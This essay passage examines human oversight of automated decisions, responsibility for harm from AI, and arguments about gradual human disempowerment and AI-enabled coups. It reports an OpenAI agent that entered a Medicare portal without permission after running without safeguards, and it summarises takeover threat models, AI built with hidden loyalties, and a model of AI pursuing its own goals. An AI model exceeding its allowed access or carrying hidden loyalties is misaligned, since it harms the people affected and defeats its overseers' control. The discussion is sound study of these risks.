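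Naming a responsible person could counteract the label, and many companies have put an executive in charge of AI governance. According to People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, appointing one often achieves less than the org chart suggests. Even with a clear title, an executive who has no time to read the agents' work is like Aghion and Tirole's overloaded principal.

### Can an oversight rule do harm?

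Many governments allow officials to use an algorithm on condition that a person oversees it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed about 40 such policies and found two flaws: the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask of them, and as a result the policies legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing them.

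The second claim is more serious because it means an oversight rule can be worse than useless. Suppose people protest against benefits software that gets 10% of claims wrong, and the minister promises that a clerk will approve every refusal. The protests fade, and the office keeps the software. The clerk has 43 seconds for each claim and approves nearly all of them. When a refusal turns out to be wrong, the supplier can blame the clerk who signed it, and the minister can say that a person made the decision. Green argues that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. Under this proposal, the public would then review the plan and decide whether to approve it.

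Whether an oversight rule does harm depends on what would have happened without it. If the protests would have forced the minister to withdraw or repair the software, promising a clerk's signature made claimants worse off. If the office would have used the software anyway, even a hurried clerk may help a few people, provided she doesn't reverse more good decisions than bad ones. The text of a policy doesn't show what would have happened without the rule, so the survey shows that the danger exists but not how often it occurs.

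Defenders of oversight can reply that it works when overseers have time, information, authority and no penalty for objecting, and that it fails mainly where organisations don't provide these conditions. Several earlier cases support this view. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, who could consult the original records, caught many wrong risk scores, but did worse where dismissing a case could require a supervisor's approval. Australian tribunal members could overturn unlawful debts, while Dutch officials had no power to help a mother who was only €200 short.

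How much each condition helps depends on the others, much as with the tasks in an O-ring process. If each of the four holds for 80% of wrong decisions, independently of the others, all four hold for only 41% of them. Giving reviewers unlimited time raises that share to 51%. If reviewers have no authority to change a decision, the share is zero however much time they get.

Meeting all four conditions is still not enough. Most bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, although they had the authority to do so and could see information it lacked. An overseer also has to be able to tell when she is right and the machine is wrong. The Allegheny screeners saw scores distorted by a technical fault, a kind of mistake that a person with the right records can recognise. The judges were second-guessing forecasts about people, which nobody could check at the time. Oversight is therefore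 more promising for catching broken data or misapplied rules than for improving on a working system's judgement.

An agency can measure how well its reviewers catch errors before it relies on them. It could slip 100 claims with known errors into their ordinary work and count how many they catch. If they caught 44, the true rate would probably lie between about 34% and 54%, which is enough to show that more than a third of such errors get through. This test would supply the kind of evidence Green asks for. It would also show defenders of oversight which conditions were missing, such as enough time, if reviewers caught far more errors when given more of it.

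Green and his critics disagree less about what good oversight needs than about whether agencies will pay for it. At twenty minutes a claim, reviewing every decision would take the benefits office as many hours as deciding every claim did before it bought the software. The software would then save nothing in wages, so the office would need better or faster decisions to justify it. A minister who bought the software to cut staff has a reason to settle for ten reviewers spending 7.2 minutes on each claim, and to still call this human oversight when the time per claim falls to 43 seconds.

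## Who answers for the harm a hybrid organisation does?

Suppose a reviewer who has 43 seconds for each claim approves a wrong refusal, and the claimant loses her flat. The reviewer relied on the software. The supplier built the software to the ministry's specification, the ministry chose the target, and the director decided how many reviewers to employ. Each contributed to the harm and can blame somebody else. Philosophers disagree about whether machines make it harder to identify who should answer for harm. Courts and legislatures must decide whom the claimant can sue before that disagreement is settled.

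### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. One common answer is to blame whoever is at the top, but a minister may have known nothing about the decision. Another is to blame the whole organisation, but that treats the official who objected the same as the one who caused the harm.

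Thompson preferred to judge each official separately. He held an official responsible if something she did or failed to do helped cause the outcome, and she did not act from ignorance or compulsion. He found most of the usual excuses weaker than they sound. An official who signed is not excused by the fact that a colleague would have signed if she had refused. An adviser shares responsibility for advice that he could expect others to follow. Ignorance excuses only people who could not reasonably have known better, so it would be a poor excuse for the officials who left legal advice against Robodebt in draft.

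Thompson's method can deal with software as long as people understand what the software does. The designer who wrote income averaging into a program made a choice, and so did the official who approved it.

### Machines that learn

In *The Responsibility Gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that makers and operators have less control over machines that learn. The maker of an ordinary machine answers for faults in its design, and the operator answers for using it against the instructions. This is fair because each can know and control the part they answer for. Engineers can read rules that a programmer wrote by hand, but a neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can read as rules. A system that keeps learning while in use may also behave in ways its maker never tested. Matthias concluded that if nobody could have predicted or prevented what a machine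 did, nobody can fairly be blamed for it, so society must either do without such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

Many current AI models stop learning once they are in use, so a benefits office can at least test the version it will run. But an agent that browses the web and writes its own programs will meet situations that no test covered, so the difficulty Matthias described can arise even when the model never changes.

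Deborah Johnson (2015), who studies the ethics of technology, replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* that a responsibility gap will appear only if people allow one. Engineers and managers decide whether to release a machine whose behaviour they cannot predict, and society can hold them responsible for that decision. The law already treats dangerous animals similarly. A tiger's keeper is liable for the harm it does, even if he could not have known whom it would hurt.

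Some people in business agree. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Jerry Caviston, chief executive of the software company Archive360, says that an organisation that gives an agent access to its systems can't simply blame the vendor when something goes wrong. Vendors have an obvious interest in this view. It is reasonable when the customer decides what the agent may do, but less so when only the vendor can inspect or change the model.

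Johnson's reply works better for compensation than for blame. An office might test its software thoroughly and still harm one claimant in 10,000. It can pay her even if nobody did anything shameful, as people often do after accidents. She might still feel that a payment isn't an admission of fault, and Matthias has a point there. For most claimants, though, the more urgent problem is that nobody pays, or that whoever pays can't prevent the next mistake.

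### The person nearest the crash

People may also close the gap by blaming the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that height, stalled the aircraft. Many accounts stressed the pilots' errors and gave much less attention to the automation that had left them unprepared.

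In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Accident investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone instead of the road. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that automation encourages. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

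The driver was partly at fault, because she could have looked up, but a moral crumple zone can form even around someone who made a mistake. She bore an unfair share of the blame, since Uber had far more power than she did to make the system safe. A benefits reviewer who has 43 seconds for each claim has a better excuse than the driver, because reading one claim more carefully would leave her less time for the next.

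Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware, quoted in ITPro, proposes that accountability should follow "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". An employee would then answer only for decisions she was really able to make, and the executive who designed her role would answer for the rest.

### Could the machine answer for itself?

The law already holds some non-human entities responsible. A court can order a corporation to pay damages even when no employee is to blame. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) compares AI systems with corporations because both are non-human entities that pursue goals and affect the world.

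List and Philip Pettit showed in *Group Agency* (2011) why a corporation's decisions need not be only its members' decisions added together. Suppose a panel of three must grant a benefit if the claimant has a low income and lives in the district.

| Panel member | Low income? | Lives in the district? | Grant the benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
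| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on each condition and then applies the rule, it grants the benefit even though two of its three members would refuse it. The decision depends on the panel's procedure as well as its members' opinions, so it makes sense to hold the panel itself to account.

List tentatively concludes that an AI system could also be a responsible agent if it could recognise moral reasons and act on them. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if their makers build them to do this or somebody has agreed in advance to accept liability.

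The comparison between AI agents and corporations is weaker when it comes to punishment. A fine affects a company because the company has money, and its managers want to keep that money and can change what the company does. An AI agent with legal personality would have only the assets that somebody gave it. A firm could put its riskiest agents into a subsidiary with £10,000 in the bank, and victims with £5 million in losses would recover almost nothing. *Of, For, and By the People* (Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, 2017) makes this objection, warning that people could use legally responsible robots to shield themselves from liability. Minimum capital or compulsory insurance would help, but then the insurer and the owner would be answering for the harm.

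### When a score counts as the decision

European law leaves responsibility with people and organisations, and tries to stop them from passing it back and forth. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

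The word "solely" leaves a loophole. In Germany, the credit agency SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay, and banks used its scores when deciding on loans. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. But the bank had never seen the formula, so it could hardly explain the score.

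In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The court reasoned that people would otherwise face a gap in legal protection. This means that a supplier who sells the benefits office only a score may legally be making the decision, even though a clerk signs the letter.

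The ruling doesn't define "strongly". An executive quoted by ITPro suggests that people who approve 99% of an AI's proposals are probably just rubber-stamping them. A high approval rate is a useful warning sign but a poor test, because if the software is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer would also approve 99% of its proposals. A court would learn more from whether the reviewer had the time and information to disagree, and from which cases she changed.

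The EU's AI Act deals with those conditions more directly. Its rules for high-risk systems cover many uses in hiring, dismissal, credit scoring and public benefits. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Breaches can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined.

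Article 26 comes close to banning the moral crumple zone, because an employer who gives a reviewer no authority would break the law before anyone is harmed. But it sets no minimum time for a review, and the EU has postponed the high-risk duties for these uses to 2 December 2027.

Neither article guarantees compensation to a particular victim. A revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers of defective software liable even if they weren't careless. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a purely financial loss such as a wrongly refused benefit. Someone with that kind of loss would have to rely on an appeal, data-protection law or their country's ordinary law of damages.

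### A chatbot, a hiring tool and a refund

When his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page on the site said the airline gave no such refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay him. The airline argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

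The ruling binds no other court. The case was also easy, because one company ran the chatbot, published the correct policy and held the customer's money, and Moffatt had a screenshot of the promise.

*Mobley v. Workday* is harder because the work and the decision belong to different companies. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and been rejected every time, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday instead of the employers. Workday replied that it only supplied tools and that employers made the decisions.

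In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case against Workday continue on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. She distinguished Workday's software from a spreadsheet or an email program, which a manager might use to discriminate but which takes no part in the choice. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim. Under these rulings Workday might have to answer for discrimination by its software, but the judge had not yet decided whether the software had discriminated.

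State legislatures are also dividing up responsibility. A 2026 California law deals with firing decisions that AI makes alone, so its effect will depend, as with Article 22, on how much a person must contribute before a decision no longer counts as the AI's alone. Illinois's SB 315 includes a duty to audit, which avoids that problem because auditors examine the system itself. Audits can find faults before anyone sues, and they don't require a victim who knows that software played a part, as lawsuits do, but they don't compensate anyone.

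Suppliers sometimes pay without going to court. The consultancy Deloitte wrote a A$439,000 report on welfare compliance for an Australian government department. According to AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*, academics found that it cited works that did not exist and misquoted a court judgment. Deloitte acknowledged some use of generative AI, corrected the report and refunded part of the fee. Deloitte owed its client reliable work, however much of the text a model had written.

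In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) propose that whether a firm can hand over responsibility along with the work depends on how hard the result is to check and on whether a contract or a profession's rules allow somebody else to answer for it. Reading figures off an invoice is easy to check, so a firm can buy it in as a component. Signing off a company's accounts is hard to check and hard to transfer, so the evidence, the review and the signature tend to stay together. No data support the theory yet, but the Air Canada case fits its main point. The airline had moved work to a chatbot, and the tribunal found that the airline was still responsible.

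Hydari and Muzaffar also describe "rule debt", which builds up when staff write an organisation's rules into informal instructions for agents. A clerk might tell her agent to treat a claim as withdrawn if the claimant doesn't reply within ten days. Nobody approves the instruction, tests it or records when it changes. If a claimant sues a year later, the office may be unable to establish which rule decided the case or who made it.

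### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally entered an Australian government website without permission. The case tests most of these ideas because nobody had told the agent to break in, the harm was small, and an unusually detailed record shows what people did afterwards.

The agent was researching public spending on medicines and ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models. It opened public and non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". An OpenAI spokesperson told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that a review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed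 patient records.

The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which reconstructs the sequence of events from those documents.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened | Who learned of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opened the files | Nobody, on the published record |
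| By 12 August | OpenAI recorded the breach during a review of past agent runs | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | Nobody new |
| 11 September | Staff found the email in their daily check | Services Australia's security team |
| 15 September | Staff confirmed the weakness, rated its impact "low" and took the portal offline | More executives and the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency |
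| 17 September | The agency's security chief gave a briefing | Senior advisers to the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher |
| 19 September | The minister's team passed on the news | The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and the AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September | Albanese announced the breach | The public |

The public heard about the breach 97 days after it happened. The record suggests that no person knew about it for the first 54 days. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days before it sent the email. Another nine days passed before the news reached the prime minister's office, and five more before the announcement.

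OpenAI had an earlier chance to disclose the breach when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September. The breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report based on Guardian Australia's coverage. It is unclear from the published record whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

Officials were slow too. Services Australia checked the inbox only once a day, and its staff spent several days confirming the problem before they told the intelligence agency. They also worried about publicity. On 18 September the security chief, Garrett McDonald, wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent. The next day one of the minister's staff asked him whether the AI Safety Institute knew, and suggested briefing it "as we will get asked when they were advised". The minister's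 office had a reason to end the delay because it expected to have to answer for it.

### What the October hearing established

On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Altman had declined to come, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

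Kwon gave two reasons for the delay. The company had wanted more facts before it contacted anyone, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. Its staff had also seen the breach as a technical matter, so they wrote to technical staff instead of ministers. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him describing what "people were thinking", a phrase that illustrates the problem of many hands because it doesn't identify anyone. He said OpenAI would now notify others even when it had only partial information. It was also monitoring models in real time during tests, and had reported a more recent hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

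Most importantly, he admitted that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email. The agency could hold the company to account only because the company reported itself. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged at the hearing that they make such reports at their own discretion, and both said they would welcome a legal duty to make them.

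A member of the committee asked whether OpenAI's staff had used AI to write the email. Kwon said he didn't think so but would check. Antena 3 reports that staff had used it for some of the wording and formatting, and that people had checked the final version. Using AI to draft the email matters much less than waiting four weeks to send it, but a senior executive evidently did not know how his company had produced an important notice.

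None of this shows the kind of responsibility gap Matthias feared. Perhaps nobody could have predicted what the agent did on that portal, but people chose to run it on the open internet without its usual safeguards and without watching it closely enough to notice. The 29 days of silence that followed involved no machine decision.

Even so, OpenAI has faced few legal consequences. The Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned, but did not publish the review. The government plans a regulator that can penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026)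 notes that the recommendation was only to "consider" mandatory reporting. Australia does not yet require such reporting, as the legislation is not due in parliament until 2027.

The EU already has reporting deadlines for the most powerful general-purpose models, which Fortune (2026) gives as 15 days for serious incidents and two days for the gravest. If a 15-day limit had applied in Australia from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. That assumes a breach with so little direct harm would count as serious. A deadline also can't start before the company knows about the breach, so it would not have affected the first 54 days.

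The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose AI models do harm that the companies didn't take reasonable steps to avoid. Britain has used this form of offence against corporate bribery since 2011. It suits the problem of many hands because a prosecutor doesn't have to find the one employee with a guilty mind. Instead, the company has to show that it had proper precautions in place, which it knows far more about than any outsider.

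### Does it help to name one person?

"If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running," Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make told ITPro. ITPro points out that the named owner must also be able to change or suspend the work. Naming an owner who lacks that authority does little more than establish in advance who will be blamed.

Suppose a ministry makes one official at the benefits office answerable for its software and fines her £20,000 whenever a serious fault harms claimants. The risk of such a fault is 10% a year. If she can suspend the software and insist on repairs, an effort that costs her the equivalent of £1,000 a year cuts the risk to 4%. Her expected fine falls by £1,200 a year, so the effort is worthwhile for her. If she has no power over the software, the same effort might cut the risk only to 9% and save her £200. She won't make the effort, and she still faces an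 expected fine of £2,000 a year. Claimants are no safer than before, and may be less safe, because a director who can pass the fine to her has less reason to spend money on repairs.

British banking, for example, holds named people responsible for areas where they have authority. Senior managers in banks must have written statements of their responsibilities, and regulators can fine those who fail to take reasonable steps in their own area. When the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in 2018, many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. They also fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for not making sure that the supplier was ready. He had been in charge of the work and could have demanded better evidence, so he was not just a scapegoat. The bank's fine was about 600 times as large as his, which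 gave its board a strong reason to prevent such failures too.

A named person with little power can still be useful for passing on information. If OpenAI and Services Australia had each named an official to report AI incidents to the other, the news need not have waited in a public inbox or taken nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Such an official would need only the authority to call her counterpart without asking permission first. It would be fair to hold her responsible for calling late, but not for the breach itself.

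Authority doesn't help much without information either. Someone at OpenAI could presumably have stopped the agent on the day it entered the portal, but for the next 54 days no one with that power seems to have known there was anything to stop.

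## Would institutions still serve people if machines did most of the work?

Fines, named officials and reporting deadlines protect people only as long as parliaments, courts and regulators have reasons to enforce the rules. Some of those reasons are moral or legal, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that others are practical. A state needs citizens to pay taxes and staff its offices, and a firm needs workers and customers. If AI removed those needs, people could lose influence over economies and states even if no AI system rebelled and existing institutions adopted the technology smoothly.

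### An argument in six steps

Kulveit and colleagues assume that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though often imperfectly and never automatically. They attribute this to two things. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human labour and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy or a state without it.

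In the United States, household spending is about 70% of national output, and about 60% of output pays for labour, so the economy is largely people making things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues, citing the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that governments also needed people, as skilled workers and willing soldiers, and that this is partly why they extended schooling and political rights.

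The third premise is that people lose both kinds of influence if AI takes over the work. A strike achieves little if software can do the strikers' jobs. If household spending fell from 70% of output to 7%, a boycott by one household in ten would cost sellers 0.7% of output instead of 7%. Votes would still be legally binding, but politicians might rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones, so winning an election would change less.

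Fourth, institutions already reward some things that harm people, and AI may be better at pursuing them. A media company that earns more when people can't stop watching could use AI to test thousands of versions of a programme. Fifth, the losses spread from one institution to another. Sixth, if enough institutions drift in this way, people may become unable to control resources or influence outcomes, possibly to the point where they can't get food and shelter.

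The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and the benefits office is a reason to doubt a crude version of it. States spend large sums on pensioners and on people too ill to work, whose labour they will never need. But those people can vote, and most have relatives who work and pay taxes, so their treatment doesn't show how states would treat a whole population whose labour they didn't need.

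### The economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people might be richer than today, living on investments or state payments instead of wages, but control a shrinking share of a much larger economy. In the absolute form, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some necessities become unaffordable.

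Culture has so far had a similar safeguard. Ideas need people to spread them, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could sustain a harmful one without many human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts ended up in training data, and models from other companies can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another. But it did little harm, and it relied on people to post the conversations, so it doesn't show that a pattern can last without people.

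For the state, the change would appear first in its accounts. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of national output:

L / (1 + εL)

Here L is labour's share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. With ε at 0.5 and L at 60%, labour taxes can raise at most 46% of output. If L falls to 6%, the maximum is just under 6%. A government would then have to rely mainly on other taxes, and it would lose one reason to care whether its citizens are skilled and productive.

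Kulveit and colleagues argue that when one institution makes up for another's failure, the burden shifts to the first. If workers lose their wages, for example, the state can tax AI companies and send everyone a payment. Citizens, whom the state used to depend on for money, would then depend on the state and need it to keep serving them. Failing institutions can also influence the ones that might correct them, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both laws and public attitudes.

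Redistribution makes people dependent on the government, but that isn't obviously worse than having no redistribution. A person with no wage and no payment has even less influence than one whose payment a minister could stop. The danger would depend on how hard the payment is to stop, for instance whether that takes a minister's signature or a change to the constitution.

### Competition without a culprit

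All of this could happen without anyone wanting it. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes processes that continue regardless of which people, firms or machines carry out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It hardly matters who is in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member to stay behind.

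In Critch's main story, companies use AI to automate management, and companies that hold back lose business. The automated companies trade with each other faster than people could, until they supply one another with nearly everything they need. He calls this network a "production web". In a second version, companies automate engineering before management. In a third, banks automate instead of being bypassed, and countries with strict rules loosen them or fall behind. In each version, people lose control and then die out as the companies use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen.

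Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains such outcomes through roles, such as producer and consumer, and market structure, including whether there are monopolies or unions. On this view, a regulator changes little by shutting down one reckless company, because another takes over its role.

These are stories, so they show that such a process is conceivable but not how likely it is. They also leave a gap, because competition forces a company to produce efficiently, but its owners can still decide what to do with the profit, and they need air too. A simple calculation suggests that competition would put more pressure on companies to remove human approval than to stop sharing profit. Suppose a company earns 20% a year on its capital and reinvests all of it. A rival that gives a twentieth of its profit to people grows by 19% a year and is about 15% smaller after 20 years. If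 another rival has people approve every major decision and the delays halve its growth to 10%, it is less than a fifth of the first company's size after 20 years.

If delays are that damaging, competition would push people out of decisions long before it made supporting them unaffordable. That outcome is closer to relative disempowerment than to Critch's ending. But people who have lost their say in decisions would depend on whoever makes those decisions to keep supporting them.

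Governments are under similar pressure from one another. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state's power used to rest on wealth and population, but may come to depend on how many advanced chips it has and how capable its AI is. If Tilly was right, military rivalry once gave rulers a reason to look after the people who filled their armies. The same rivalry could now lead them to spend money on data centres instead of on those people.

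### Who would carry out the order?

Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a wider workforce, which spreads power through society. The director of the benefits office likewise needs her clerks to reject every claim from one district. If each of the 22 clerks independently has a 10% chance of resisting the order, there is a 90% chance that at least one will. If software replaces the clerks and only one technician, who is equally likely to resist, has to give it the instruction, the chance is 10%.

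In practice, clerks don't decide independently whether to refuse an order. They watch one another, and a manager can frighten all of them at once. Australian and Dutch officials also administered harmful policies for years, so refusal by staff is a weak check when a harmful policy looks like an ordinary rule. It is probably stronger against an order that nearly everyone recognises as outrageous, such as one to fire on a crowd.

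Davidson and colleagues worry most about armies. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, provided they kept other forces from intervening. A head of state might insist that military robots put his commands first. The head of an AI company might build a hidden loyalty to himself into its AI, and each generation would pass it on to the next one it helped design. After a coup, the new ruler could use AI to replace anyone who went on strike, and even his own supporters. All this assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons development and strategy, and robots that can replace soldiers. In April 2025, the researchers described this as far beyond the AI of the time.

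Unlike gradual disempowerment, a coup is planned, and a few people gain the power that the rest lose. But gradual disempowerment makes a coup easier, because every office that replaces its staff with AI removes people who might have refused to take part. A government might automate its police for honest reasons and leave the system to a less honest successor. Developers could build AI that refuses unlawful orders, but this would restore the check that human staff provided only if the person giving the orders couldn't alter or replace the AI.

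### A bargain between people and AI

Mohseni asks how much AI would concede to people if it had goals of its own and cared nothing for them. In his model, people and AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get a share x, and their welfare is

1 − e^(−sx),

where s is how productive the resources are in their hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their welfare was about 0.63. If AI makes resources four times as productive for people, they need only a quarter of them to be as well off as before, since 4 × ¼ = 1.

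How much the AI will concede depends on its independence, θ, the fraction of its productivity it would keep without people's help. Alone, it could use all the resources at productivity θ. With people's help, it works at full productivity but only on the share 1 − x. It gains from cooperating only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so it will concede less than 1 − θ. People gain only if they get more than a quarter, so both sides can gain from a deal only if θ is below 0.75. The table gives this limit for other levels of productivity.

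| Productivity of resources for people, compared with before AI | Share people need to be as well off as before | Independence below which both sides can gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 0.50 |
| 4 times | 25% | 0.75 |
| 20 times | 5% | 0.95 |
| 100 times | 1% | 0.99 |

These limits assume that keeping people able to work takes less than the share in the middle column. If it takes more, the larger share sets the limit. With growth, a smaller share is enough to satisfy people, so exchange can protect them for longer. But once the AI is fully independent, anything it gives them is a pure loss to it.

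Even below the limit, people may not get a good deal. Suppose resources are four times as productive, the AI is 50% independent, and people would lose half their earlier welfare if they couldn't reach a deal with it. The AI could give them nearly half the resources and still gain. If it had almost all the bargaining power, it would offer about a tenth, provided that was enough to keep them working. They would accept because refusing would leave them no better off. They would then be about half as well off as before AI.

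People's other source of leverage is the damage they could do. In the fourfold case, they would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of a fully independent AI's potential output. If the AI were 90% independent, its remaining need for them would count for 10%, so the power to destroy a little over 15% might be enough. The threat weakens as the AI grows, because the power to destroy 30 units of output is a threat to 30% of 100 units but only 3% of 1,000.

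Without leverage, people would have to rely on the AI caring about them. Let α be the weight it gives to their welfare, 1 − α the weight it gives to its own output, and κ its output per unit of resources. At full independence in the fourfold case, α must be at least

0.25κ / (0.25κ + 0.63).

That is about 28% when κ is 1 and 98% when κ is 100. The percentages depend on the units for welfare and output, so only the increase is meaningful, and even that assumes the AI can always use more resources. If its goals could be satisfied, or if people's productivity grew as fast as its own, the AI would not have to care almost perfectly.

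Competition makes it harder to sustain AI systems that care about people. Suppose some systems give people a quarter of their resources, others give nothing, and each kind spreads in proportion to what it keeps. The selfish kind takes over unless it loses more than a quarter of its resources to penalties on average. If monitors catch half of the selfish systems and confiscate 40% of what they hold, the average loss is only 20%, so the selfish kind still takes over.

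Mohseni's model also suggests that treating people as a single group may be a mistake. If the AI can get the same help from any of several groups, they undercut one another and none gains from supplying it. In one of his examples, 5% of the population controls something the AI can't do without, such as computing. That group stays better off than before AI until independence reaches about 0.92, even if the AI gives no weight to anyone's welfare. For everyone else to stay better off, the AI must already give their welfare a weight of 0.81 when independence is only 0.5.

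All of this depends mainly on the assumption that AI systems act as if they had their own goals, which may differ from the ones their developers intended. The systems wouldn't have to be conscious to do this. Mohseni also assumes, without deriving it, that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. If new tasks kept appearing that only people could do, θ might never get close to 1.

### What oil states can tell us

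No state yet funds much of its government with income from AI, but some do so with income from oil or another natural resource. Political scientists call these rentier states. Their rulers need less tax from citizens and can buy the loyalty of soldiers and powerful families. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that governments serve people partly because they need them, rentier states should be less accountable.

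In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Michael Ross (2001) examined 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, both inside and outside the Middle East. He found tentative support for three explanations: low taxes and handouts weaken people's demand for a say in government, oil revenue pays for security forces, and growth based on oil brings fewer of the social changes that tend to produce democracy.

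Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) disputed the claim that oil and mineral wealth makes countries more authoritarian in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* Oil states differ from other states in many ways, and a country may have had kings or generals in charge long before anyone drilled there, so they compared countries with their own past, using records that go back to the nineteenth century. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and many of their tests pointed to a benefit for democracy.

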